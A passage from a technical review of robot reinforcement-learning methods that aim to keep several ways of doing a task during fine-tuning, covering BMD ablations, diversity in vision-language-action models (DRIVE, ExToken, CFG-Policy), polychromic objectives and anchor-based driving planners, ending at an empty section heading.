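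| Classifier and steering policy not updated after discovery | 0% | 0.00 of 2 | 0.00 |

The paper's text appears to swap the labels for two of these rows. It uses "NO-PRE" for the version without later updates and "NO-FT" for the version without the discovery stage. But it also calls the absence of later updates catastrophic, and the results table lists the score of zero under "NO-FT". The rows above use the labels in their ordinary sense, with "NO-PRE" for no discovery stage and "NO-FT" for no later updates, because only this reading fits the paper's written conclusion.

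On this reading, most of the improvement didn't depend on a separate discovery stage. Mode-averaged success rose from 50% to 79% when the robot received both rewards from the start, and the discovery stage added another 20 percentage points. The task reward therefore didn't force all the codes into one behaviour, as it could have while the classifier was still untrained. But the results were less reliable without the discovery stage. An entropy of 0.74 corresponds to about a 79:21 split between the grips, and an average coverage of 1.33 means that at least one of the three runs failed to master both.

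Gradually lengthening the episodes made a difference of similar size. Without it, the robot still used both grips fairly evenly (about 63:37) but succeeded less often. The standard deviations for the two versions are 11 and 8 percentage points, so three runs of each are too few to tell which part matters more.

Ordinary residual correction succeeds in every episode on Lift without any bonus, so the outdated bonus in the last row was worse than none. Longhini and colleagues attribute the failure to the new states that fine-tuning leads to, where the old classifier can't recognise the codes. The bonus can then become a severe penalty. With four codes, a classifier that gives the true code a probability of 0.001 produces a bonus of $\log 0.004 = -5.5$, while the highest possible bonus is 1.39. The robot may then learn to avoid states it has to pass through to lift the peg. The test stopped updates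 to both the classifier and the steering policy, so it can't show which caused the failure.

This evidence for staging comes from one task with two modes and one kind of fine-tuning. It doesn't show how much a discovery stage helps on Avoid, where many routes separate late and more are at risk. If the version without the stage also had less training overall, that would explain part of the difference.

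### Choosing the number of codes and the bonus weight

The number of codes made a large difference in navigation with the goals rotated by 45 degrees:

| Codes | Residual with BMD | Direct with BMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 of 4 goals, 100% success | 3.00 of 4 goals, 100% success |
| 8 | 4.00 of 4 goals, 100% success | 2.33 of 4 goals, 64% success |
| 16 | 4.00 of 4 goals, 100% success | 2.00 of 4 goals, 79% success |

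Every run with four codes lost one of the four goals, probably because two codes shared a goal. If so, half the episodes would go to that goal and a quarter to each of two others. This split has an entropy of 0.75, close to the 0.74 reported for both methods.

Longhini and colleagues attribute the lost goal to the inference model, which can treat slightly different paths as separate modes. According to *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, a common remedy is to show the inference model only a robot's horizontal position. That can't help here, because the state already contains only position.

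Spare codes solved the problem for residual correction by making it less likely that a goal had no code. But for direct fine-tuning, more codes lowered success. With eight codes, the standard deviation of 45 percentage points suggests that one of the three runs failed almost completely. Entropy remained at 0.99, so the robot still set off towards different goals but often missed them.

The main results use different numbers of codes for different methods. The figures for the 45-degree rotation match 16 codes for residual correction and 4 for direct fine-tuning, which is one of the best settings for each method. With 4 codes for both, residual correction would have no advantage in this test.

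More codes don't create more modes if the pretrained policy has few. In Franka Kitchen, steering with 64 codes had an entropy of 0.30, equivalent to using between two and three orders equally often. The pretrained policy's entropy was about the same, at 0.33.

Longhini and colleagues also varied the bonus weight $\lambda$ on Lift with residual correction, and success fell as $\lambda$ rose. They plotted only the success rate, so we can tell from the test when the bonus becomes too strong, but not when it becomes too weak to keep both grips. An engineer would need both limits to choose $\lambda$ for a new task.

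### Removing the steering policy after training

BMD might keep several behaviours available only when a code selects them. To test this, Longhini and colleagues removed the steering policy after training on Lift and fed the diffusion policy ordinary random noise again.

The residual version still covered both grips without the codes. Its mode-averaged success fell only from 99% to 94%, and its entropy from 1.00 to 0.93, equivalent to a split of about 65:35. The correction network had therefore learned to improve both grips. This is a stronger result than the high coverage with codes, because it shows that a generative policy used in the ordinary way can be fine-tuned to high success and still keep two modes.

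Removing the steering policy also barely changed the direct version's results, but that version had already lost one grip. The test doesn't apply to the steering version, because removing its steering policy leaves only the pretrained policy.

### Agreement between training runs

For ANYmal, Longhini and colleagues compared three training runs by giving each the same sequence of codes for 1,024 episodes. In two runs, each code led to a different goal. In the third, two codes led to the same goal, and the robot never reached one of the four. Success rates for the goals the robot still reached ranged from 89% to 100%.

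A code's meaning changed from run to run. No code led mainly to the same goal in the first run as in either of the others, though half of the codes led mainly to the same goal in the second and third runs. This follows from the method, since the bonus doesn't depend on which code goes with which goal. Engineers therefore can't transfer a table of codes from one trained robot to another and have to check what each code does after every training run.

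### Sensor noise and a damaged joint

Longhini and colleagues then repeated the ANYmal experiment, comparing steering with and without BMD under two disturbances. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the robot's observations in one test and immobilised the first joint of one leg in the other.

| Disturbance | Pretrained policy, success | Steering alone | Steering with BMD |
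|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 32% | 100% success, 1 of 4 goals | 96% success, 4 of 4 goals |
| Immobilised joint | 5% | 98% success, 1 of 4 goals | 69% success, 2 of 4 goals |

Noise made little difference to BMD. With the damaged leg, success rates at the four goals were 2%, 79%, 92% and 98%. The robot could still reach three of them fairly reliably, although one rate was just below the 80% threshold. The low overall success comes mainly from the goal it almost never reached.

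With codes drawn at random, BMD succeeds 69% of the time here, compared with 98% for ordinary steering. An engineer who tests each code and keeps the best one would also get about 98%, and could still reach a second goal 92% of the time. BMD could not handle more severe damage. When Longhini and colleagues immobilised the second joint instead, the pretrained robot fell over immediately, so there were no behaviours to preserve.

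The paper describes the comparison policy as trained under the same disturbances, so the experiment tests fine-tuning in altered conditions, not how a robot performs when it meets a new obstacle or breaks a joint after training.

### The untested benefit

Longhini and colleagues did not test whether a robot could still succeed by another route if its preferred one was blocked after training. Coping with that situation is one of the main reasons for wanting several modes, and they write in their summary for general readers that variety matters for adapting to new situations and recovering from disturbances.

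Kumar and colleagues, who did run such tests on SMERL, also analysed when a stored alternative should help. In their analysis, the best policy for the changed environment must have been nearly as good as the best one in the original environment, and it must produce the same movements in both. A box blocking the left-hand route around an obstacle meets these conditions if the right-hand route is almost as good, because the arm can pass on the right exactly as before. A broken leg joint generally doesn't, because it changes how the robot moves on every route. Keeping several modes should therefore help most when a change rules out some behaviours and leaves others untouched.

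BMD also has not been tested on real robots. Simsir and Oguz have shown that their steering method, LP-DS, can transfer from simulation to a real arm, where it raised success from 18 to 33 of 40 attempts at picking up and placing a cube, and from 11 to 17 of 20 attempts at hanging a mug. But they counted successes and not modes, so it remains unknown whether variety preserved in simulation is also preserved on a real robot.

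LP-DS is also an alternative to BMD. It needs no codes or classifier, and with a tight limit on changes to the noise, it kept several routes on both the four-goal task and Avoid. No published work compares the two methods on the same tasks. BMD's experiments also don't include a KL penalty, so they can't show whether its extra networks achieve more than keeping the policy close to the pretrained one.

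Longhini and colleagues designed BMD to find different ways of doing a single task. They expect large datasets covering many tasks would need a more structured set of codes, perhaps with one level for the task and another for the way of doing it.

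## Vision-language-action models: less variety overall, more ways to succeed

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations of many tasks, and increasingly fine-tune them on reward afterwards.

Researchers measure variety in a vision-language-action model's behaviour by how similar its trajectories are. Nobody has listed the behavioural modes of such a model the way Jia and colleagues listed the 24 routes in Avoid. Two papers from 2026 measured trajectory similarity and seem to disagree about how reward training affects variety.

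### Are the trajectories becoming more alike?

*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, July 2026) reported that attempts grew steadily more alike throughout training, while success levelled off early. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) also found that attempts as a whole grew more alike. But successful attempts grew less alike, while the success rate rose from 41% to 75% for one model and from 52% to 77% for another.

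| | Kong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, both flow policies |
| Simulated tasks | LIBERO-Object | Pick-and-place in ManiSkill3 |
| Training before the reward | A single demonstration | Ordinary imitation training |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Basis for comparing attempts | A separate video network | The robot model's own image and language features |
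| Similarity of all attempts | Rose | Rose |
| Similarity of successful attempts | Not measured separately | Fell |

The two studies agree on the only quantity that both measured. Overall similarity can rise even if successes become more varied, because it averages over pairs of successes, pairs of failures and mixed pairs. With a success rate of $s$, it is

$$S_{\text{all}} = s^2 S_{\text{ss}} + 2s(1-s)\,S_{\text{sf}} + (1-s)^2 S_{\text{ff}}.$$

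Suppose the average similarity between two successes falls from 0.9 to 0.8 during training, while pairs that include a failure stay at 0.5. If the success rate rises from 41% to 75%, the average similarity across all pairs still rises from 0.57 to 0.67, because many more pairs now consist of two successes. This could also have happened in Kong and colleagues' experiment. Their model may also have started with less variety, since it had learned from one demonstration.

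Early in training, a robot's successes may be a narrow sample of what it tries. For example, a robot might go left and right equally often but succeed in 80% of its attempts on the left and 2% on the right. Its overall success rate is then 41%, and 98% of its successes are on the left. If training raises the success rate on both sides to 75% without changing how often the robot chooses each side, its successes split evenly between left and right. They become more varied because more of its attempts on the right succeed, even though it has discovered no new route.

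Longhini and colleagues' Reach task followed this pattern, as fine-tuning made both sides reliable. On Avoid, where the pretrained policy seldom failed, fine-tuning removed most of the routes. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ had success rates of 75% and 77%, so they still had many failures left to correct. In the three-outcome problem, most of the shift towards one route came after success had passed 90%, so longer training of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ might still narrow their range of successes.

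### Pass@K and Coverage@K

Li and colleagues also tested how many attempts are needed to reveal what $\pi_0$ can do. They ran up to 256 attempts at each of 32 combinations of task and starting state, both before and after reward training.

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success,

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

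At $p = 0.41$, this gives a 41% chance of success with one attempt and 88% with four. At $p = 0.75$, it gives 75% and 99.6%. The gap between the models therefore shrinks as $K$ grows, as Li and colleagues also found in their data. The original model could often succeed, but needed more attempts.

A robot that always goes left can have a perfect Pass@K, so Li and colleagues added Coverage@K to measure breadth. Their reference set contains all the successes from the original model's 256 attempts, and Coverage@K is the share of that set that a model matches in $K$ attempts. When they tested the original model, they didn't let a trajectory match itself.

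The fine-tuned model covered much more of the reference set at small $K$ and needed far fewer attempts to match the original model's coverage. Coverage is better evidence about lost modes than the similarity curves are, because the reference set contains behaviours the model had before reward training.

However, Coverage@K also rises with the success rate. Eight attempts contain about three successes at a rate of 41% and six at 75%, so the fine-tuned model has about twice as many chances to match a reference trajectory. Comparing equal numbers of successes would remove this advantage. Coverage@K can also stay high when a rare mode is lost. If 95% of the reference trajectories pass on the left, a model that has lost the right-hand route can still match nearly all of them, whereas mode coverage would give both routes equal weight.

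### DRIVE: a bonus for unusual successes

Li and colleagues concluded that directly rewarding varied successes might help a robot cope with unfamiliar conditions. Their method, DRIVE, collects and compares eight attempts at the same task from the same starting conditions. At each decision, it averages the model's image and language features into one list of numbers, so each attempt becomes a sequence of these lists.

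Comparing two sequences step by step would make a slow attempt look different from a fast one. DRIVE therefore uses a global alignment kernel, which adds up the similarity over every way of matching the two sequences in order:

$$G(t,u) = \kappa(z_t, z'_u)\,\big[G(t-1,u) + G(t,u-1) + G(t-1,u-1)\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the similarity of two individual steps. The three terms let either sequence move forward alone or both move together. The normalised similarity $\tilde K_{ij}$ is the final value divided by the geometric mean of the two sequences' similarities to themselves.

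The distinctiveness of attempt $i$ in a group of $N$ is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \tilde K_{ij}.$$

DRIVE rescales $d_i$ among the successful attempts, from 0 for the least distinctive to 1 for the most. It multiplies this score by a weight $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.10 and adds the result to the reward at the end of the attempt. Failed attempts get no bonus, but DRIVE still counts them as behaviour already tried when it compares the successes. Like SMERL, DRIVE rewards variety only when the robot does the task well, but it needs no mode codes.

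The rescaling has two side effects. If only one attempt in a group succeeds, its bonus is zero, because it is both the least and the most distinctive success. If all eight succeed by the same route, small differences between them can still earn the full bonus, unless those differences fall below a minimum that Li and colleagues set. DIAYN had a similar weakness.

The alignment also doesn't fully remove differences in speed. Two attempts whose features are identical at every step, one with 10 steps and the other with 15, get a similarity of 0.47 instead of 1. This happens because the number of possible alignments grows quickly with length and the normalisation corrects for this only partly. An unusually slow or fast success can therefore earn a bonus without taking a different route. More varied durations could also explain part of the fall in similarity among successes.

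### Gains under changed conditions

Li and colleagues tested DRIVE on the simulated benchmarks LIBERO-Plus, ManiSkill3 and RoboTwin 2.0. The changed conditions included lighting, camera positions, backgrounds, instructions and object positions. The table gives average success rates.

| Training | $\pi_0$, familiar | $\pi_0$, changed | $\pi_{0.5}$, familiar | $\pi_{0.5}$, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
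| Imitation only | 36.6% | 29.2% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary reward fine-tuning | 66.6% | 48.1% | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| With more exploration noise | – | – | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| With a KL penalty | – | – | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| With a looser upper limit in PPO | – | – | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 88.2% | 73.1% |

On $\pi_0$, more than half of the 5.3-point gain under changed conditions comes from RoboTwin, where the robot rings a bell or presses a stapler. These two tasks count for as much in the average as all four LIBERO-Plus suites, where the mean gain was 2 points. On $\pi_{0.5}$, DRIVE finished only half a point ahead of PPO with only its upper clipping limit raised, from 1.20 to 1.28. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied across training runs, so it's unclear whether such a small lead would hold if the experiment were repeated.

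When $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on ManiSkill3, successes late in training were more varied with DRIVE than with ordinary fine-tuning, while variety across all attempts differed only moderately between the two methods. Giving the bonus to failures as well led to lower success late in training, which supports restricting the bonus to successes.

Variety and performance improved together in these results, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Knowing another way to do a task should help most when something blocks the usual way. New lighting or a different tabletop doesn't block it, so the benefit may come from something else. For example, a robot that practises more varied movements also sees more varied images, which could make it less sensitive to changes in appearance. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the robot switched to another way of doing the task when conditions changed.

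On a real two-armed robot, average success under changed conditions rose from 64.1% (77 of 120 attempts) with ordinary fine-tuning to 73.3% (88 of 120) with DRIVE. The tasks were again the bell and the stapler, with added objects, a new background or new lighting. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

### Does the bonus leave the best policies unchanged?

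Li and colleagues state a theorem that DRIVE's bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. Their proof follows a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It concerns extra rewards of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Moving to a state with high potential earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the same amount, apart from discounting. Over a whole episode of $N$ steps, almost everything cancels:

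$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The robot's actions can affect where the episode ends but not $\Phi(s_0)$. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the remaining term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can therefore change the best policy. In the paper's example, one goal gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent gets a higher shaped return by choosing the goal with no reward.

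The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally subtracts each bonus at the next step, so a bonus given at the final step would never be subtracted.

DRIVE doesn't meet this condition. Its potential at the end of a successful attempt is the rescaled distinctiveness $\hat d_i$, between 0 and 1, and the whole bonus is $\alpha\gamma^{N}\hat d_i$. The proof treats the final state like any other, which in effect assumes that later rewards cancel the bonus. That would happen in a task that continued forever, but these episodes end, so the bonus remains.

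For example, suppose a group of eight attempts all succeed, six by the left route and two by the right, and that two attempts have a similarity of 1 if they share a route and 0 if they don't. The distinctiveness is then $2/7$ for each attempt on the left and $6/7$ for each on the right, which DRIVE rescales to 0 and 1. If the reward for success is 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, attempts on the left get a reward of 1 and those on the right get 1.1, ignoring discounting.

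Under the original reward, a policy that always goes left is as good as any other that always succeeds. DRIVE gives this policy no bonus because its attempts are all identical, while a policy that splits its attempts evenly receives about 0.023 more per attempt. The bonus therefore changes which policies are optimal.

If the potential were zero at both the start and the end of every attempt, each attempt would receive a total bonus of zero. The bonus wouldn't encourage variety in the final policy, because the original reward doesn't favour a varied policy over a repetitive one.

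Rewarding variety can also make the policy somewhat less reliable. At $\alpha = 0.1$, trying a rare route can have a higher expected reward than a guaranteed success on the common one, even if the rare route fails up to 9% of the time. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore involves a trade-off between variety and success, much like choosing the bonus weight in BMD.

Two other features of DRIVE put it outside the scope of the original theorem. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed during training, whereas an attempt's distinctiveness depends on the policy's other attempts. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the guarantee to rewards that depend on whole trajectories, including those of other episodes. But their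 proof also requires a condition on how the shaping ends, so it doesn't establish the guarantee for DRIVE.

### ExToken: variety as a way of exploring

Kong and colleagues wanted varied attempts for a different reason, which was to learn from less practice. They first compared three ways of training on each round of attempts:

- collect 1,024 attempts and train on all of them
- collect 512 and train on all of them
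- collect 1,024, discard the half that most resemble the others and train on the remaining 512.

The 512 selected attempts worked as well as the full 1,024 and much better than 512 unselected ones. This supports the conclusion that the more repetitive half of the attempts added little, which is narrower than Kong and colleagues' conclusion that diversity matters more than quantity. Selection also didn't reduce the amount of practice, because the robot had to make all 1,024 attempts before the researchers could choose among them.

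Their method, ExToken, tries to produce varied attempts directly. For the LIBERO tasks, it works as follows:

1. The video network summarises each demonstration, and a clustering algorithm sorts each task's demonstrations into six groups.
2. Each group gets a token, an extra symbol in the model's input. The model learns by imitation to associate each token with the movements in its group.
3. During reward training, different tokens prompt the robot to try different movements. In the simplest version, ExToken draws them at random.
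4. A small selector network learns which token works best from a given starting image and instruction. In the full method it trains alongside the robot model and still samples different tokens.
5. After training, the selector always picks the token it rates highest.

The tokens serve the same purpose as mode codes, but they come from clusters of demonstrations, whereas BMD discovers its modes without labels or clusters. Some clusters are not recognisable ways of doing the task. In clothes folding, one cluster contained attempts that began by straightening a badly placed garment, and another contained attempts that smoothed the cloth after folding. The first cluster may reflect how the garment was lying rather than a choice of folding method.

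ExToken may protect rare behaviours during training. Kong and colleagues score a token by the average reward of its GRPO group, which implies that all attempts in a group share one token. GRPO then compares an attempt only with others under the same token, so a less common behaviour isn't compared directly with a more common one.

The selector brings back the competition because it learns to favour the tokens with the highest reward. After training, it uses only one token for any given starting state, so the robot no longer uses the variety that helped it explore. The other tokens still exist, and an engineer could try them if the chosen behaviour failed, but Kong and colleagues didn't test how well they work after training.

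On LIBERO, they compared ExToken with GRPO without tokens, using the same data and 512 attempts in each of 100 training steps:

| LIBERO suite | GRPO | ExToken |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Object | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Goal | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| Long | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Average | 96.8% | 98.2% |

Success was already high on all four suites, leaving little room for improvement. The largest gain, 2.6 points, came on the longer tasks. With 256 attempts per step, ExToken reached 93.4% and GRPO 90.3%, but with 128, both became unstable. Kong and colleagues suggest that spreading so few attempts over several tokens makes the training signal too noisy. Three clusters per task worked about as well as six, and ten worked slightly worse.

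ExToken was also used to train real robots to fold clothes, wipe a table, pour water and put pens in a holder. The baseline was Evo-RL, which alternates between collecting attempts and retraining. In the original settings, ExToken's average success rate was 6.25 percentage points higher, equivalent to five more successes in 80 attempts. The gaps were largest when conditions changed. With unfamiliar clothes, for example, ExToken folded successfully in 18 of 20 attempts and Evo-RL in 14. As with DRIVE, the experiment doesn't show whether the robot coped better because it had another way to do the task or because it had practised in more varied situations.

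### CFG-Policy: keeping the old model in the mixture

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, aim to protect pretrained behaviour by freezing the original model and training a copy of the part that generates actions. At every denoising step, their method mixes the two velocity fields:

$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{frozen}} + w\,v_{\text{trained}}.$$

CFG-Policy mixes the fields of the pretrained model and a trainable copy. The two fields start out identical, so the mixture initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model. PPO then adjusts only the copy. The mixing borrows from classifier-free guidance, which steers image generators by combining two predictions. Residual correction also keeps the original network, but it adjusts a finished action, whereas CFG-Policy influences the action while it is being generated.

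For diffusion models, Ding and colleagues show that the mixture approximately multiplies the two policies' probabilities, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{frozen}}^{\,1-w}\,\pi_{\text{trained}}^{\,w}$. Suppose the frozen model splits 50:50 between left and right and the trained copy has moved to 99:1. With $w = 0.5$, the mixture goes left about 91% of the time, so including the frozen model slows the loss of the right-hand route.

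It doesn't set a limit, though, because PPO rewards the behaviour of the mixture and not of the copy alone. The trained copy can produce any desired field $v^*$ in the mixture by learning

$$v_{\text{trained}} = \frac{v^* - (1-w)\,v_{\text{frozen}}}{w},$$

which cancels the frozen model's influence completely. The value of $w$ matters too, and the paper is inconsistent about what it means. The algorithm and implementation notes give the trained copy the weight $w$, as above, but an equation in the main text gives that weight to the frozen model. At 0.98, one of the values tested, the frozen model would contribute 2% under one reading and 98% under the other.

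Ding and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on 64 fixed scenes for each of four RoboTwin tasks:

| Task | $\pi_0$, ordinary | $\pi_0$, CFG-Policy | $\pi_{0.5}$, ordinary | $\pi_{0.5}$, CFG-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 82.81% | 98.44% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Pick up two bottles | 43.75% | 57.81% | 12.50% | 15.62% |
| Rotate a QR code | 34.38% | 42.19% | 7.81% | 10.94% |
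| Grab a roller | 92.19% | 93.75% | 100% | 100% |

On $\pi_0$, the first two tasks show substantial gains of 10 and 9 scenes. On $\pi_{0.5}$, each gain is only two scenes. Ding and colleagues didn't measure behavioural variety, so we can't tell from these results whether the frozen model preserved any modes.

They also used the mixture to train simulated walking robots from scratch. The frozen part was a policy trained to seek novelty, and the other part learned the task. Returns rose on all five robots with both algorithms they tried. But the final robots run without the novelty-seeking policy, so here too variety helps during training but is not kept afterwards.

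### Losing a task is different from losing a mode

A vision-language-action model can also lose the ability to do a whole task. For example, it might become unable to put a pot on a stove while improving at everything else.

Losing a task differs from losing a mode within a task because the instruction determines which task the robot attempts, while the robot chooses its own route. The robot therefore keeps practising a task it now does badly, but it gets no practice on a route it stops choosing. A task can become just as hard to recover if success falls to zero, because no attempt then earns a reward.

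The method that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu designed against task loss adjusts exploration noise as the robot moves. It judges whether a state is new from the prediction error that DDiffPG also uses. It counts the robot as doing badly if the estimated return is low or if five separate estimates disagree. These two signals set the noise for the next step:

| | Doing well | Doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 0.12 | 0.36 |
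| New state | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The controller is not given the task the robot is doing. Even so, in the two runs with usable logs, noise averaged about 0.28 on the three weakest tasks and about 0.18 on the three strongest, so the robot explored more on the tasks it did poorly and disturbed its reliable skills less.

No task collapsed with this controller, whereas some did with fixed or learned noise. Overall success still fell from 65% before fine-tuning to 56–59%, compared with 32–51% with fixed noise and 17–32% with learned noise. In the worst fixed-noise run, the model lost six tasks while improving at the seventh, which suggests that tasks can compete for the same network.

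Less noise alone doesn't explain the protection, because the controller's noise averaged about 0.24, close to the fixed setting of 0.25. Lowering the fixed noise to 0.15 prevented collapse in one run but not in another. Three runs per method are too few for firm conclusions. A standard test comparing the controller with fixed noise gives a p-value of 0.40, and even if all three runs of one method had collapsed and none of the other, the p-value would be 0.10.

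## Changing which attempts are compared: polychromic objectives and driving planners

Policy-gradient methods compare attempts with a shared baseline, so two routes compete even if both succeed. Scaling rewards by how often an outcome occurs changes the values being compared. Some researchers instead change the comparison itself, either by judging several attempts together or by putting different manoeuvres in separate groups.

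### Scoring a set of attempts

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, give a single score to a set of $n$ attempts from the same state $s$:

$$f(s, \tau_{1:n}) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\Big)\, d(s, \tau_{1:n}).$$

The first factor is the average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second measures variety. In the experiments, it is the number of different behaviours in the set divided by $n$, or zero if all the attempts are alike. A set therefore scores zero if all its attempts fail or all are alike. Every attempt in a set gets the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets from that state.

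The polychromic objective needs several attempts from the same state, so PPO has to change. Hamid and colleagues first run eight attempts. They then pick two states along each attempt, reset the simulator to each state and run eight more attempts from it, for a total of 136. From the eight attempts that start at each chosen state, they form four sets of four. At other states, PPO computes its usual advantages. In the grid tasks, the set's advantage also applies to the five steps after a chosen state, because ordinary updates at those steps could cancel the variety.

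Suppose eight attempts start from one state. Seven pass an obstacle on the left and succeed, and one tries the right and fails. A set of four that includes the failure has an average reward of 0.75 and two behaviours among four attempts, so it scores $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. A set without the failure has an average reward of 1, but its attempts all pass on the left, which counts as zero diversity, so it scores $1 \times 0 = 0$. Half of all possible sets include the failure, so the average score across sets is 0.1875.

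| Attempt | Ordinary advantage | Average advantage over all sets |
|---|---|---|
| Each success on the left | +0.125 | −0.027 |
| The failure on the right | −0.875 | +0.188 |

The failed attempt gains probability because the rest of its set succeeded, whereas DRIVE gives failures no bonus. The extra practice on the right-hand route is useful if that route can work, but the attempt gains just as much probability if the route is impossible.

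If the robot succeeds on the left with probability $p$ and otherwise goes right and fails, the expected score for sets of four is $\tfrac12(p - p^4)$, which is highest at $p = 0.63$. The best policy under this objective therefore fails 37% of the time. It still fails about 10% of the time with two equally good routes and collisions as a third behaviour, but never fails with three good routes. Hamid and colleagues don't report these figures, which apply to a single choice between behaviours. They do prove that a very common success eventually stops gaining probability, and that mixed sets can gain probability even if some members fail.

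### Coverage in grids, graphs and mathematics

Hamid and colleagues tested polychromic PPO on BabyAI and MiniGrid, simulated grids of rooms in which an agent carries out tasks such as finding a red ball. They pretrained a policy on expert demonstrations and fine-tuned it on 50 fixed configurations per task. They counted two attempts as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. They also reduced the usual penalty for slow successes, which had disadvantaged longer routes.

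The table gives success rates from the usual starting point, then from starting points in other rooms. REINFORCE is an older, simpler policy-gradient method.

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34% / 30% | 73% / 41% | 46% / 21% | 80% / 61% |
| Pickup | 21% / 15% | 40% / 22% | 33% / 13% | 63% / 33% |
| Synthseq | 20% / 20% | 45% / 19% | 32% / 17% | 47% / 31% |
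| Bosslevel | 21% / 24% | 33% / 23% | 39% / 27% | 45% / 34% |
| Four Rooms | 70% / 65% | 90% / 83% | 89% / 15% | 92% / 89% |

A bonus for rarely tried actions made REINFORCE more competitive from the usual start, where it reached 56% on Pickup and slightly outperformed polychromic PPO on Synthseq and Four Rooms. Polychromic PPO led on every task from the new starting points.

Hamid and colleagues also counted how many BabyAI configurations each policy solved at least once in repeated attempts. With many attempts, REINFORCE and PPO solved fewer than the pretrained policy. Polychromic PPO matched or beat the pretrained policy at almost every number of attempts. Its coverage kept rising until about 80 attempts, while the others levelled off at about 20. Like Pass@K, this measure doesn't show how many ways a policy can do a task.

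Another test comes closer to counting modes. A network had to name triangles in graphs it had learned in pretraining, and each valid triangle was a separate way to succeed. After fine-tuning with PPO, more of the network's answers were valid, but it produced fewer distinct triangles than the pretrained network. Polychromic PPO produced slightly fewer valid answers than PPO, but more distinct triangles than the pretrained network or any other method.

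*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) applied the objective to a language model solving mathematics problems. A second model sorted the answers by strategy to measure their variety. The paper compared the method with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a variety bonus based on the same sorting. With an added bonus of weight $\lambda$, a wrong answer is reinforced only if its variety score exceeds the average by at least $p/\lambda$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is impossible once more than half the answers are correct.

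The number of strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed flat with GRPO plus the added bonus, and rose with Poly-EPO. With 32 or more attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems than either version of GRPO, while Poly-EPO's coverage kept improving. The comparison with the added bonus is more informative because both methods used the same model during training to identify new strategies.

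### A driving planner with twenty anchors

Driving planners turn camera images and other sensor data into a path for the next few seconds. The recordings they learn from contain only one human path per scene, so a plain diffusion planner tends to produce nearly the same path every time. DiffusionDrive avoids this by sorting human paths into 20 clusters and using the centre of each as a reference path, or anchor. One anchor may go straight and another turn right. The planner adds a little noise to each anchor and denoises it to suit the scene. A selector then picks one of the 20 results.

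*FlowR2A* (2026) points out that the anchors are the same in every scene. Imitation corrects only the path from the anchor closest to what the human did, so paths from other anchors may hit cars or leave the road. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects those paths with reward training, using a version of GRPO that, like DPPO, treats each denoising step as an action.

An invented scene with three paths from each of three anchors shows why the choice of comparison group matters. In this scene, some collisions reduce the reward more than others.

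| Manoeuvre | Rewards | Advantage, all nine compared | Advantage within each anchor | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, safe | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | +1.44, +1.29, +1.14 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, 0 |
| Right turn, safe but slow | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | −0.05, −0.20, −0.35 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, 0 |
| Overtaking, always collides | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.80, −1.09, −1.39 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | −1, −1, −1 |

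When all nine paths share a group, even the best right turn has a negative advantage. Zou and colleagues argue that training would then collapse to going straight, the more common manoeuvre. The mechanism differs from that in the three-outcome problem because every anchor keeps its own share of attempts, so a turn can't disappear through lack of sampling. More plausibly, training would shift the turning anchor's paths until they resembled going straight.

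Comparing only within an anchor prevents this, because a turn competes only with other turns. But the least bad collision now gets +1.22, as much as the best safe path. Zou and colleagues therefore set negative advantages to zero and give every collision −1:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the path collides,} \\ \max(0, A) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A safe path no longer loses probability directly for being worse than its neighbours, and a collision always does.

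### Better paths, closer together

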